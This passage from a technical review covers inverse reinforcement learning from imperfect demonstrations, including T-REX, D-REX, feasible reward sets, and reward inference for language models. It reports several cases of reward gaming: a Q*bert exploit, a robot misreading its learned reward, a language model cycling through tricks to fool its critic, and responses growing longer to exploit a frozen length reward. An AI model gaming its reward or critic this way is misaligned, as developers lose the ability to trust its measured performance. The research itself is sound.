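The signs can be wrong even when the list is complete, because many features are good only up to a point. A driver wants to go faster on an empty street, but not without limit, and a following distance can be too short or too long. A designer can replace such a feature with the distance from its ideal value, but must then know that value.

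When the designer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire suggest including both the feature and its negative. The opponent can then punish any departure from the expert in either direction, so the best the learner can guarantee is to match the expert on that feature. This is a sensible fallback, but adding the negative of even one feature reduces v* to zero, because any gain on the feature is an equal loss on its negative. If the designer is unsure about every feature, the method goes back to imitation.

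Another reply is to learn the features. Shah and colleagues trained a version of MinSubFI that learned three features from judgements about which demonstrations were acceptable. It scored 2,592 on the walker, the highest result on that task, but −269 on the lunar lander and −487 with human data, far below the demonstrations. This version also needs extra judgements, which the original method was meant to avoid.

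Shah and colleagues also found policies that often dominated demonstrations but earned less true reward than the demonstrations did. On the hopper, GAIL dominated demonstrations 6.4 times as often as a random demonstration did, yet its average return was 601, against 858 for the demonstrations. On the walker, behavioural cloning had a ratio of 8.73 and an average return of 526, against 891 for the demonstrations. Dominance implies a better return only if the true reward is built from the listed features with the listed signs, and in these tasks it apparently was not. Shah and colleagues chose features that were relevant to each task but did not reveal its true reward, because designers usually know some relevant features without knowing the true reward.

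The concern is greater where people disagree about which features matter. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) applies subdominance to automated decisions about people, such as predictions of who will reoffend. Its classifier is trained to beat earlier decisions on accuracy and on three measures of fairness between groups. In four tests, it beat between 96 and 100 percent of those decisions on all four measures at once. The earlier decisions came from other algorithms, some with added noise, not people. Memarrast and colleagues state that the classifier would not account for any idea of fairness outside its measures. They add that if the original decision-makers were not well-intentioned, it could beat them on every measure and still not be fair enough. They recommend optimising the right trade-off directly whenever someone can specify it.

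### When no policy dominates every demonstration

If the courier's city has only routes A, B and C, knowing which features are good or bad does not help to choose between them. Ziebart and colleagues try to get as close to dominance as possible, so they report the percentage of demonstrations dominated. But if one courier always hurries and another always protects the parcel, a route halfway between may suit neither, and the learned slopes determine whose trips count for more.

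Some recent work keeps the different styles apart. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) studies experts on the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. It aims to reproduce each expert's policy, sharing data between experts, but doesn't try to outperform them. Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, do seek improvement. They compare the whole distribution of the learner's behaviour with that of the demonstrations, under a range of reward functions. The learner can then keep both a fast style and a careful style, and improve each.

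A related method, which uses rankings, gives some idea of how much overall reward a policy gives up when it has to improve things for everyone. In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) started with a simulated robot that had learned from two kinds of demonstration. Two simulated judges both wanted short paths, but only one minded if the robot crossed grey areas. The method moved probability from one path to another only when neither judge would object. Measured in standard deviations of the original policy's reward, one judge gained 0.62 and the other 0.44. Under a competing method, one judge gained 1.80 and the other lost 0.22. On a reward that weighted the judges equally, the competing method gained 1.77 and the rankings method 1.09.

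## Learning from ranked or graded demonstrations

In a city with only routes A, B and C, a learner that knows only that minutes and jolts are both bad can't tell which route to take, but one comparison from the courier would be enough to decide. Trip A took six minutes less than trip B but had two more jolts, so if the courier reports that A was better, one jolt must be less bad than three extra minutes. A must then also be better than C, so the learner can drive A every day and do better than the courier's average.

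The comparison also helps with routes that the courier never tried. Suppose a new route, F, takes 20 minutes with 5 jolts. F is better than A on both features. It beats B if a jolt is worth less than 10 minutes, and it beats C if a jolt is worth less than about 5.3 minutes. Both conditions hold, so the learner can conclude that F is better than all three trips, although it has more jolts than B and C. The learner doesn't need to know that a jolt is worth exactly two minutes. F's true cost is 30, compared with 36 for the courier's best trip.

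A learner can work out how to do better than two poor attempts by comparing them, because the difference between them shows which changes are improvements. The comparison also rules out any reward that scores the two trips equally, such as one that is zero everywhere. The learner still needs to know whether each feature of a trip raises or lowers the reward. Otherwise, the comparison would also fit a courier who enjoyed jolts so much that they preferred A to F.

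When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two. Brown and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, each randomly chosen comparison removes half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons would remove 99 percent of them. Real comparisons overlap, so once the courier has ranked A above B, ranking A above C may add nothing. Rankings can also reveal the order of options that a good demonstrator never chooses.

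### Learning a reward from rankings

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation). A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and R̂(τ) is the sum of its rewards over demonstration τ. The probability that demonstration τⱼ is better than τᵢ is then

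P(τⱼ better than τᵢ) = exp(R̂(τⱼ)) / (exp(R̂(τᵢ)) + exp(R̂(τⱼ)))

This is the Boltzmann formula applied to a choice between two recordings. Training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log P(τⱼ better than τᵢ)

with the sum running over all pairs in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ. If the network gives the better demonstration a total of 3 and the worse one a total of 2, the probability is 73 percent and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If it gives them the opposite totals, the pair adds 1.31. Training therefore raises the reward of states that are common in the better demonstrations and lowers the reward of states that are common in the worse ones.

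From the courier's three trips alone, a learner could not tell whether the courier values a jolt at two minutes or four. Under this formula, a courier would rank A above B 88 percent of the time if they value a jolt at two minutes, and 12 percent of the time if they value it at four. One comparison moves the odds between the two values from even to about 7.4 to 1. Ranking all three pairs moves them to e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1, if the courier judges each pair separately.

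Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so T-REX trains on short pieces of them. It picks two demonstrations at random, cuts a piece of the same length from each, and labels the piece from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. Some of these labels are wrong, because a poor demonstration can contain a good stretch, but the method produces thousands of training examples. For video games, the piece from the better demonstration also has to start at least as late as the other piece, which encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses.

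Finally, T-REX runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the learned reward, only once rather than after every revision of the reward. It needs a record of the demonstrated states but not of the demonstrator's actions.

### Results on robots and video games

Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on three robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each robot had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. To produce demonstrations, the researchers trained a policy by reinforcement learning on the true reward, saved it at regular intervals, and recorded one run from each saved version. They ranked the runs by their true scores and gave T-REX only the worst ones. The table shows the distance travelled.

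| Robot | Runs used | Best demonstration | Cloning | GAIL | T-REX | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Worst 9 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| Half-cheetah | Worst 12 | 45.0 | 23.6 | 8.4 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| Half-cheetah | Worst 24 | 89.9 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | Worst 9 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | Worst 12 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
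| Hopper | Worst 18 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant | Worst 12 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant | Worst 40 | 54.6 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight tests. It learned a faster crawl from the worst half-cheetah runs, in which the robot crawled. It failed badly on the ant task when trained on 40 runs, where the learned reward correlated less closely with the true one.

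These tests favoured T-REX in two ways. A program steadily improving at one task produces runs that go in order from worse to better, whereas a person's attempts may all be about equally good and go wrong in different ways. The researchers also added the standard task's control penalty, which discourages large forces in the joints, to the learned reward. The penalty alone did not make the robots move forward, so the learned reward was necessary, but the policies did not depend on it alone. The exact scores mattered less, since T-REX still beat the best demonstration in the same seven tests when the researchers ranked the runs by when the program had produced them.

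For eight Atari games, the network received only the screen, with the score and number of lives hidden. Each game had 12 demonstrations, again from a partly trained program. The researchers ranked them by true score, then repeated the test with rankings from paid online workers who watched the videos in pairs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of workers' rankings | T-REX, workers' ranking |
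|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven games with the true ranking and on five with the workers' rankings. This is good evidence that the method tolerates mistakes in the rankings, although each score comes from the best of three training runs.

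The enormous scores on Q*bert are less impressive than they look, because the learned reward predicted true scores poorly in that game and the policy had found a repeatable way to score that no demonstration contained, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. The result counts as a success only because success was measured by the game's own score.

T-REX also learned from games played by human novices, ranked by true score. It beat the best novice on Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but did worse on Ms Pacman and on Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0 and the best novice scored 2,600. Brown and colleagues note that these last two games, like Hero, involve navigating a maze while balancing several objectives.

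### Making a ranking by adding noise

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), by three of the four researchers behind T-REX, needs nobody to rank anything. It makes its own ranking from ordinary demonstrations:

1. Train a clone of the demonstrator.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and its usual action otherwise.
3. Rank each run above all the noisier ones.
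4. Train a reward function on these rankings, as in T-REX.
5. Train a new policy on that reward function.

The method assumes that the clone is clearly better than random behaviour. If so, features that become more common as noise increases are probably bad, those that become rarer are probably good, and those that stay the same probably don't matter.

For the courier, this would show that minutes and jolts are both bad, but not how many minutes a jolt is worth. Suppose the clone averages 30 minutes and 4 jolts, and adding some random turns raises these to 38 minutes and 6 jolts. Any positive penalties for minutes and jolts would make the noisier trips worse, so the ranking is no evidence that a jolt is worth two minutes rather than four. The value the network learns depends partly on how quickly noise worsens each feature, which is a fact about the roads rather than the courier's preferences.

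D-REX can also learn to reward a habit that doesn't serve the demonstrator's goal. If the courier always makes the same needless detour, the clone does too. Random turns make the detour less common, so it appears most often in the highest-ranked runs, and the network learns to reward it.

More noise does not always make behaviour worse. In Breakout, the player has to release a new ball after losing one, and a clone without noise may never do so until a few random actions get it playing again. Brown and colleagues found that clones often got stuck in Atari games, so they used 2 percent noise as the lowest level. They also added recordings in which the player did nothing and ranked these last. Without these recordings, the learned reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and some policies stayed at the start screen collecting it. They acknowledge that the added recordings build in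 some knowledge of the task, and that doing nothing might be best in very risky situations.

To check that D-REX had learned more than a bonus for survival, Brown, Goo and Niekum trained another policy with a reward of 1 for every time step.

| Game | Best demonstration | Clone | Reward for survival | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 5,584 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 69 | 95 |
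| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 0 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −5 | −10 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 624 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on every game except Pong. But the survival reward also beat it on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so those results are weak evidence that D-REX inferred what the demonstrator wanted. Enduro and Seaquest are much better evidence, because a player can survive indefinitely in those games without scoring. D-REX also beat the best demonstration on two simulated robots, by 77 percent on the hopper and 418 percent on the half-cheetah, although GAIL did better on the hopper.

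Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, point out that D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores their size. They prove that, with three runs, D-REX's loss function puts the middle run's return halfway between the other two. Runs with 0, 1 and 100 percent noise would therefore get the same returns as runs with 0, 50 and 100 percent. In ten games and robot tasks, they found that performance falls along an S-shaped curve as noise increases, and that the curve's form depends on the task.

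Their method, SSRR, gets a rough reward and a policy from adversarial IRL, a relative of GAIL. It adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. It then trains a final reward function to match the curve. Trained from demonstrations that scored about 1,100 on average, SSRR's policies outscored D-REX's by 2,853 to 1,619 on the half-cheetah, 3,298 to 1,574 on the hopper and 3,944 to 2,185 on the ant. For both methods, however, Chen and colleagues chose the best of five learned rewards by comparing them with the true reward, which a real user could not do.

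They also taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five deliberately poor demonstrations. The arm's successful strokes returned the ball 32 percent faster and with more spin than the demonstrations did, but only 75 percent of its strokes succeeded.

Random noise also fails to produce some kinds of bad behaviour. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), which extends SSRR, notes that a policy that moves backwards can earn less reward than a noisy one. It therefore looks for more systematic ways to make a policy worse.

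### Accurate rankings and useless policies

A learned reward can rank almost every new pair of recordings correctly and still produce a useless policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated runs by adding varying amounts of noise to a good policy, as D-REX does with a cloned policy, but ranked the runs by their true rewards. They trained each learned reward on more than 52,000 correctly labelled pairs. The last two columns show how often policies completed the task.

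| Task | Pairs ranked correctly in testing | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward gave the failing policies higher total reward than the successful ones, so reinforcement learning was not at fault. In the feeding recordings, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so moving it towards the back of the head usually brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The resulting policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly more common in good recordings, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it.

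The test pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs, so a misleading cue worked equally well on both. Reinforcement learning then optimized the policy for the highest score, which led it into situations that the recordings hardly covered. Tien and colleagues found that errors in the rankings made the problem worse even when test accuracy stayed high. Hiding relevant information also hurt performance. When the network could not observe the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97 to 4 percent.

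Removing irrelevant inputs helped in some tasks, but more data and larger networks did not reliably help. In the scratching task, giving the network a ready-made signal for whether the robot had scratched the itch helped most. A penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. The courier's route F avoids these problems because its two features are known to be the right ones, whereas a network that learns its own features from recordings may learn the wrong ones.

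### Declared limits on each demonstrator

Rankings are also hard to apply to demonstrators who are equally skilled in different ways, such as two couriers who each know a different half of the city. Kim and colleagues use a grade for each demonstrator instead. Demonstrator k comes with a declared limit, εₖ, on how much return they lose compared with the best policy. The learner keeps every reward function r that satisfies

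best possible return under r − demonstrator k's return under r ≤ εₖ, for every k

The learner keeps only the rewards that are in every demonstrator's feasible reward set. No demonstrator has to be optimal, and the method doesn't need a formula for how demonstrators make mistakes.

Suppose the city has routes A, B, C and F, and each minute subtracts one point from a route's score. One courier always drives A, which is really 6 points worse than F. If the declared limit is 6, the learner can infer that a jolt is worth at most 2 points. Another courier always drives C, which is really 10 points worse than F. If the declared limit is 10, the learner can infer that a jolt is worth at least 2 points. Together, the two limits leave only the true value of 2 points, which makes F the best route, although neither courier drove it. Looser limits of 7 and 11.5 would leave values from 1.5 to 3, and F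 would still be best.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues' shrinkage theorem gives a condition under which it must get smaller. Let n be the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let α be the share of the new demonstrator's behaviour that falls outside those pairs. The set shrinks if

ε_new < α / n

The proof uses a reward that gives 1/n for every pair already visited and nothing elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so their demonstrations cannot rule it out. The new demonstrator falls short of the optimum by α/n, so the reward is ruled out if the declared limit is smaller than that. With 50 visited pairs and α = 0.2, this argument requires a limit below 0.004. The threshold is so small because Kim and colleagues scale rewards to add up to 1 over all pairs. The condition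 is sufficient but not necessary, so a looser limit can also shrink the set of remaining rewards.

They also prove two guarantees about how close the learner gets to the right rewards. Both concern the *gap*, the most that the truly optimal policy could fall short of the best policy under any remaining reward. If the gap is zero, the truly optimal policy is best under all the remaining rewards.

When some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally, the gap is guaranteed to be at most the distance between the mixture's behaviour and optimal behaviour, plus the mixture's average limit. If the distance is 0.05 and the average limit is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.07.

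The other guarantee can hold even when no demonstrator is nearly optimal. It requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator is already close to their limit under some correct reward and falls further behind the optimal policy under the wrong one. That pushes the demonstrator over the limit and rules out the wrong reward. For example, the courier who always drives A rules out a reward in which a jolt is worth 6 points. Under that reward, C would be the best route and A would be 12 points worse, double the courier's limit of 6. But this works only when the limits are nearly exact. A generous limit satisfies the assumption that limits are never too low, but it may rule out very little.

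### Where other methods keep a constant error

Kim and colleagues prove that maximum entropy and ranking methods can keep a large error on data for which the first guarantee makes the gap of their own feasible-set method as small as desired. Their example for maximum entropy is a single choice between a right and a wrong action. One demonstrator nearly always chooses correctly and has a strict limit, while many others always choose wrongly and have a limit of 1. That limit allows any behaviour, so the feasible-set method learns nothing from them. The maximum entropy method fits everyone's choices, so enough bad demonstrators make it favour the wrong action.

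Their example for ranking methods has a best, a middling and a bad action. The data include one demonstrator who always chooses the best action, two who nearly always choose the middling action, and one who always chooses the bad action. The ranking places each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth but does not compare them with one another. Because two of the three comparisons favour the middling action, the ranking method assigns all the reward to that action.

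The example proves that such a failure is possible, but it strongly favours the feasible-set method, because the perfect demonstrator's limit of zero gives that method the answer directly. If the ranking also placed the perfect demonstrator above the middling ones, the same ranking method would give the best action most of the reward.

The experiments are a fairer test against maximum entropy. In a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals between squares, Kim and colleagues measured how far the optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, so lower is better. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the shortfall fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with 20, the last of whom was optimal. With maximum entropy, it fell from 0.594 to 0.330. The second setup is more interesting because each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from the others'. The shortfall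 fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while with maximum entropy it barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each answer was a series of up to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They then tested how often the model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. The rate rose from 64 percent with one demonstrator to 75 percent with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 percent, below the 50 percent that guessing would give.

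Some of this advantage may come from extra information. Many rewards usually satisfy the limits, including a constant one, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad. In the language-model test, the bad policy's answer had "unknown" in place of every tool. The maximum entropy method fitted only the demonstrators' answers, most of which also contained "unknown". Kim and colleagues also tested only how well the model scored answers, and did not train a model to write better ones.

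### Who sets the limits

Setting the limits requires knowing roughly how much each demonstrator loses under the true reward. A supervisor might know that a courier is usually within five minutes of the best time, but a shortfall that combines minutes, jolts and everything else the courier cares about is much harder to quantify. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown. In both experiments, they set every limit to 0.1, even for demonstrators of very different skill, which suggests that rough limits can sometimes work.

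A limit that is too high wastes information, but one that is too low can rule out the true reward, and further demonstrations cannot restore it. Suppose someone wrongly declares that the courier who always drives C is perfect. A jolt must then be worth at least 5.3 points. If the other courier's limit is 6, no value satisfies both limits, which exposes the error. But if that limit is cautiously set at 12, values from 5.3 to 6 remain. The learner then chooses C, with a true penalty of 40 instead of 30, and nothing in the data reveals the mistake.

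The neural-network version penalises violations of the limits instead of forbidding them, so it always returns some reward and is less likely to reveal a contradiction. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while monitoring these penalties and the learner's performance on separate test data. Measuring that performance requires someone who can recognise good behaviour, even if nobody can demonstrate it.

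## Inferring rewards from demonstrations for language models

Kim and colleagues only scored answers. Since late 2025, other researchers have inferred a reward from example responses, usually with a method related to GAIL, and then trained a model to write responses that earn a high reward. One test of this approach is whether the resulting model beats a model fine-tuned on the same examples. A harder test is whether it beats the examples themselves, since it can outperform the fine-tuned model and still write worse responses than the examples.

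### Fine-tuning as behavioural cloning

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. Transitions are trivial, because choosing a token simply adds it to the end of the text. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out, the probability of a response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

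π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Developers first train a model on a large body of text and then usually fine-tune it on prompts paired with expert responses. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for the capital of the US and the expert response is "Washington, DC". This supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning, because it trains the model to make the expert's response as probable as possible. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the response has a probability of 0.36, and the loss is −log 0.36, or 1.02. Training lowers the loss by raising the three probabilities.

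It also has cloning's main weakness, which is that the model continues the expert's text during training but its own text in use. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on human-written short stories. The fine-tuned model's stories resembled the human ones on the surface but lost coherence and got stuck in loops, and an AI judge rated them lower than the original model's. The researchers attribute this to compounding errors.

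### What an inferred reward could add

A reward function can score any response, including one that nobody demonstrated. A developer can use it to pick the best of several candidates or to train the model by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses text the model wrote itself, so the model trains in the states it will reach.

A reward can also train reasoning that the demonstrations leave out. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but expert data often contain only the answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) points out that the probability of the expert's answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, which is impractical to compute. With a reward for the answer, reinforcement learning can strengthen whichever reasoning led to a good answer.

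### A reward built from eight features

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, treat a whole response as a single action and describe it by eight numbers. Two are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five give the mix of topics, and the last is its length. Their method, PARED, trains a simple classifier to separate demonstrations from the model's own responses using these features, their squares and their pairwise products. That makes 44 weights, which a person can inspect. The reward is log D, where D is the classifier's estimated probability that a response is a demonstration. During reinforcement learning, PARED keeps refitting the classifier to the model's latest responses.

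Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from AI systems. For the main test, GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child. The learner was Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers repeated the test with 500 demonstrations, with a different learner (Gemma 3 4B), and with new prompts and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2. A separate AI judge compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before training. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, excluding ties.

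| Training | Qwen, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, 500 demonstrations | Gemma, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, DeepSeek demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0 | 57.9 | 50.1 | 56.1 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 64.6 | 51.7 | 71.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 66.6 |

PARED improved the fine-tuned model in all four settings, so the demonstrations contained something useful that fine-tuning had not extracted. On its own, PARED did worse than fine-tuning in the main test. Wiliński and colleagues never compared the trained models with GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek-V3.2, so there is no evidence that any trained model beat the demonstrations.

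Some of the gain may have come from another model's judgement rather than the demonstrations, because that model supplied the ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. When the researchers started from the fine-tuned models and maximised only the average of those two ratings, Qwen fell to 73.8 percent but Gemma rose to 75.9, well above its result with PARED. Closer imitation does not explain the main result either, since the measured distance between the fine-tuned Qwen model's features and those of the demonstrations roughly tripled as PARED improved the model's win rate.

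The inferred reward was less useful for choosing between finished responses. In a test with GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open-weight model, the classifier scored a demonstration above one of the model's responses 83 percent of the time for adults and 91 percent for children. But when it chose the best of the model's 16 responses, the judge preferred its choice to a random one in only 58 percent of decided comparisons. Distinguishing demonstrations from the model's responses is a different task from ranking those responses by quality. Wiliński and colleagues also found that the 16 candidates were often very similar.

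### Why the target is a match

A reward of this kind measures how closely a response resembles the demonstrations, which is not the same as how good it is. If the classifier is as accurate as possible, its output for a response with features z is

D(z) = q_E(z) / (q_E(z) + q_π(z))

where q_E(z) and q_π(z) are the shares of the expert's responses and of the model's responses that have those features.

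Suppose 20 percent of the expert's responses contain an arithmetic slip, and the model has improved until only 5 percent of its own do. For a response with a slip, the classifier outputs 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8. For one without, it outputs 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95) = 0.46. The rewards are −0.22 and −0.78, so the model gets a higher reward for making a slip. Reinforcement learning would push it back towards the expert's error rate, where responses with and without slips get the same reward, as in GAIL. If none of the features reveals slips, the reward neither encourages nor discourages them.

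PARED's actual classifier is cruder. Wiliński and colleagues show that it can no longer separate the two sets of responses once each of its 44 terms has the same average in both. Matching these averages is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with a longer list of features, and the earlier two-sided bound applies to any true reward that is a weighted sum of those terms.

Cai and colleagues start from a different formula and reach the same target. They consider a model that maximises a reward r but pays a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference model. The best policy is then

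π(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) exp(r(a, q) / β) / Z(q)

for an answer a to a question q, where Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, β is 1, and the second answer has 3 more points of reward, its probability rises from 10 to 69 percent. The learner chooses r to make the expert's answers as probable as possible, which is also the goal of fine-tuning. It does this by raising the reward of the expert's answers and lowering the reward of the model's own, much as maximum entropy IRL does. If the learner reached that goal exactly, it would give each answer as often as the expert does, including the wrong ones.

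This is consistent with the gains over fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model usually falls short of its demonstrations, so a method that gets closer to them can improve on fine-tuning without surpassing the demonstrator.

If the reward stops adapting, a model can overshoot the demonstrations, and there is no reason to expect the overshoot to be useful. Wiliński and colleagues repeated the main test with the classifier frozen after its first fit. GPT-5.1's demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, and the frozen reward gave positive weights to length. During training, the fine-tuned Qwen model's responses grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By the end, the reward ranked the model's response above a demonstration about 92 percent of the time, but the model's win rate against the original model was only 58.1 percent, compared with 79.0 percent for the fine-tuned model it started from. With regular refitting,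 responses stayed at about 648 tokens and the win rate reached 85.8 percent. When the researchers removed length from the features, freezing made little difference.

### Rewards for reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) infers a reward for the reasoning as well as the answer. In its method, R-AIRL, a second language model acts as a critic that reads the reasoning up to a given token and outputs a probability D that the reasoning is good. The reward for that token is log D − log(1 − D), which is 2.2 when D is 0.9 and −2.2 when D is 0.1.

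A critic trained only to tell the expert's text from the model's could rely on style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore also labelled the model's reasoning as good if it reached the same answer as the expert, and bad if it did not. They created more bad examples by corrupting the expert's reasoning, for instance by changing a number or flipping a plus sign.

They tested three small models on GSM8K (school mathematics with human-written solutions), MMLU-Pro (hard questions from many subjects) and MedReason (medical exam questions). The demonstrations for MMLU-Pro and MedReason came from language models. When the critic scored only the last token, R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, although several differences were small. The largest gains were on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B answered 85.8 percent of new questions correctly, compared with 70.1 percent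 after fine-tuning. When the critic scored every token, the feedback was more detailed but the method was less stable, and the same model reached only 38.4 percent.

R-AIRL depends heavily on comparing the model's final answers with the expert's. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, accuracy was 31 percent without this comparison and 56 percent with it. The demonstrations in these datasets end in the correct answer, so comparing an answer with the expert's is the same as checking it against an answer key, and no model could be more accurate than the demonstrations. R-AIRL needs no separate checking program, but it does not learn what a correct answer is from the style of the expert's reasoning alone.

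The detailed reward may be more valuable for finding mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions, changed one number or operator in each, and looked for the steepest drop in reward. With a critic based on Llama 3.1 8B, the steepest drop was within one token of the change 65.8 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent by chance. However, the critic had trained on similar corruptions, so natural errors may be harder to locate. Using the reward to choose among 16 solutions also improved accuracy in 26 of 27 tests. The largest improvement, 17.4 points, was for the unstable model, which still scored well below the fine-tuned one.

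In RARO, a method from Cai and colleagues, a critic compares an expert's answer to a question with the model's, and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The model earns 1 point if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. The same language model both writes answers and acts as the critic, which reduces the memory needed. Half of the critic's training examples come from a store of earlier answers. Without this store, the model cycled through old tricks that the critic could no longer detect.

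One test of RARO was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The demonstrations were GPT-5's solutions, without its reasoning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 40.7 percent of new puzzles after fine-tuning on the demonstrations, and 54.4 percent after training with RARO. The RARO model had learned to try combinations, check whether the result was too high or too low, and try again. Its accuracy rose from 33.1 percent with 256 tokens for reasoning to 61.3 percent with 4,096, while the fine-tuned model's stayed the same. This is good evidence that training with an inferred reward can teach a model a procedure that nobody demonstrated. But the model did not beat the demonstrations, which were all correct because the researchers had discarded the puzzles that GPT-5 failed.

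### Rewards that check the outcome

For some tasks, a program can check success by running code against unit tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one, then give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Cai and colleagues credit much of the recent progress in reasoning to reinforcement learning with such rewards. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

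A check of this kind does not limit the model to the demonstrator's level of skill. In the example with arithmetic slips, a slip would earn no reward, so the best policy would make none, even if the expert made many. A model could also receive full reward for a solution that no person had thought of.

Both sets of researchers compared their inferred rewards with a checkable reward. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, using R-AIRL's best result for each model and dataset.

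| Task | Model | Fine-tuning | Inferred reward | Checkable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 (RARO) | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 | 57.5 (RARO) | 66.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 (R-AIRL) | 89.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 50.6 (R-AIRL) | 53.5 |
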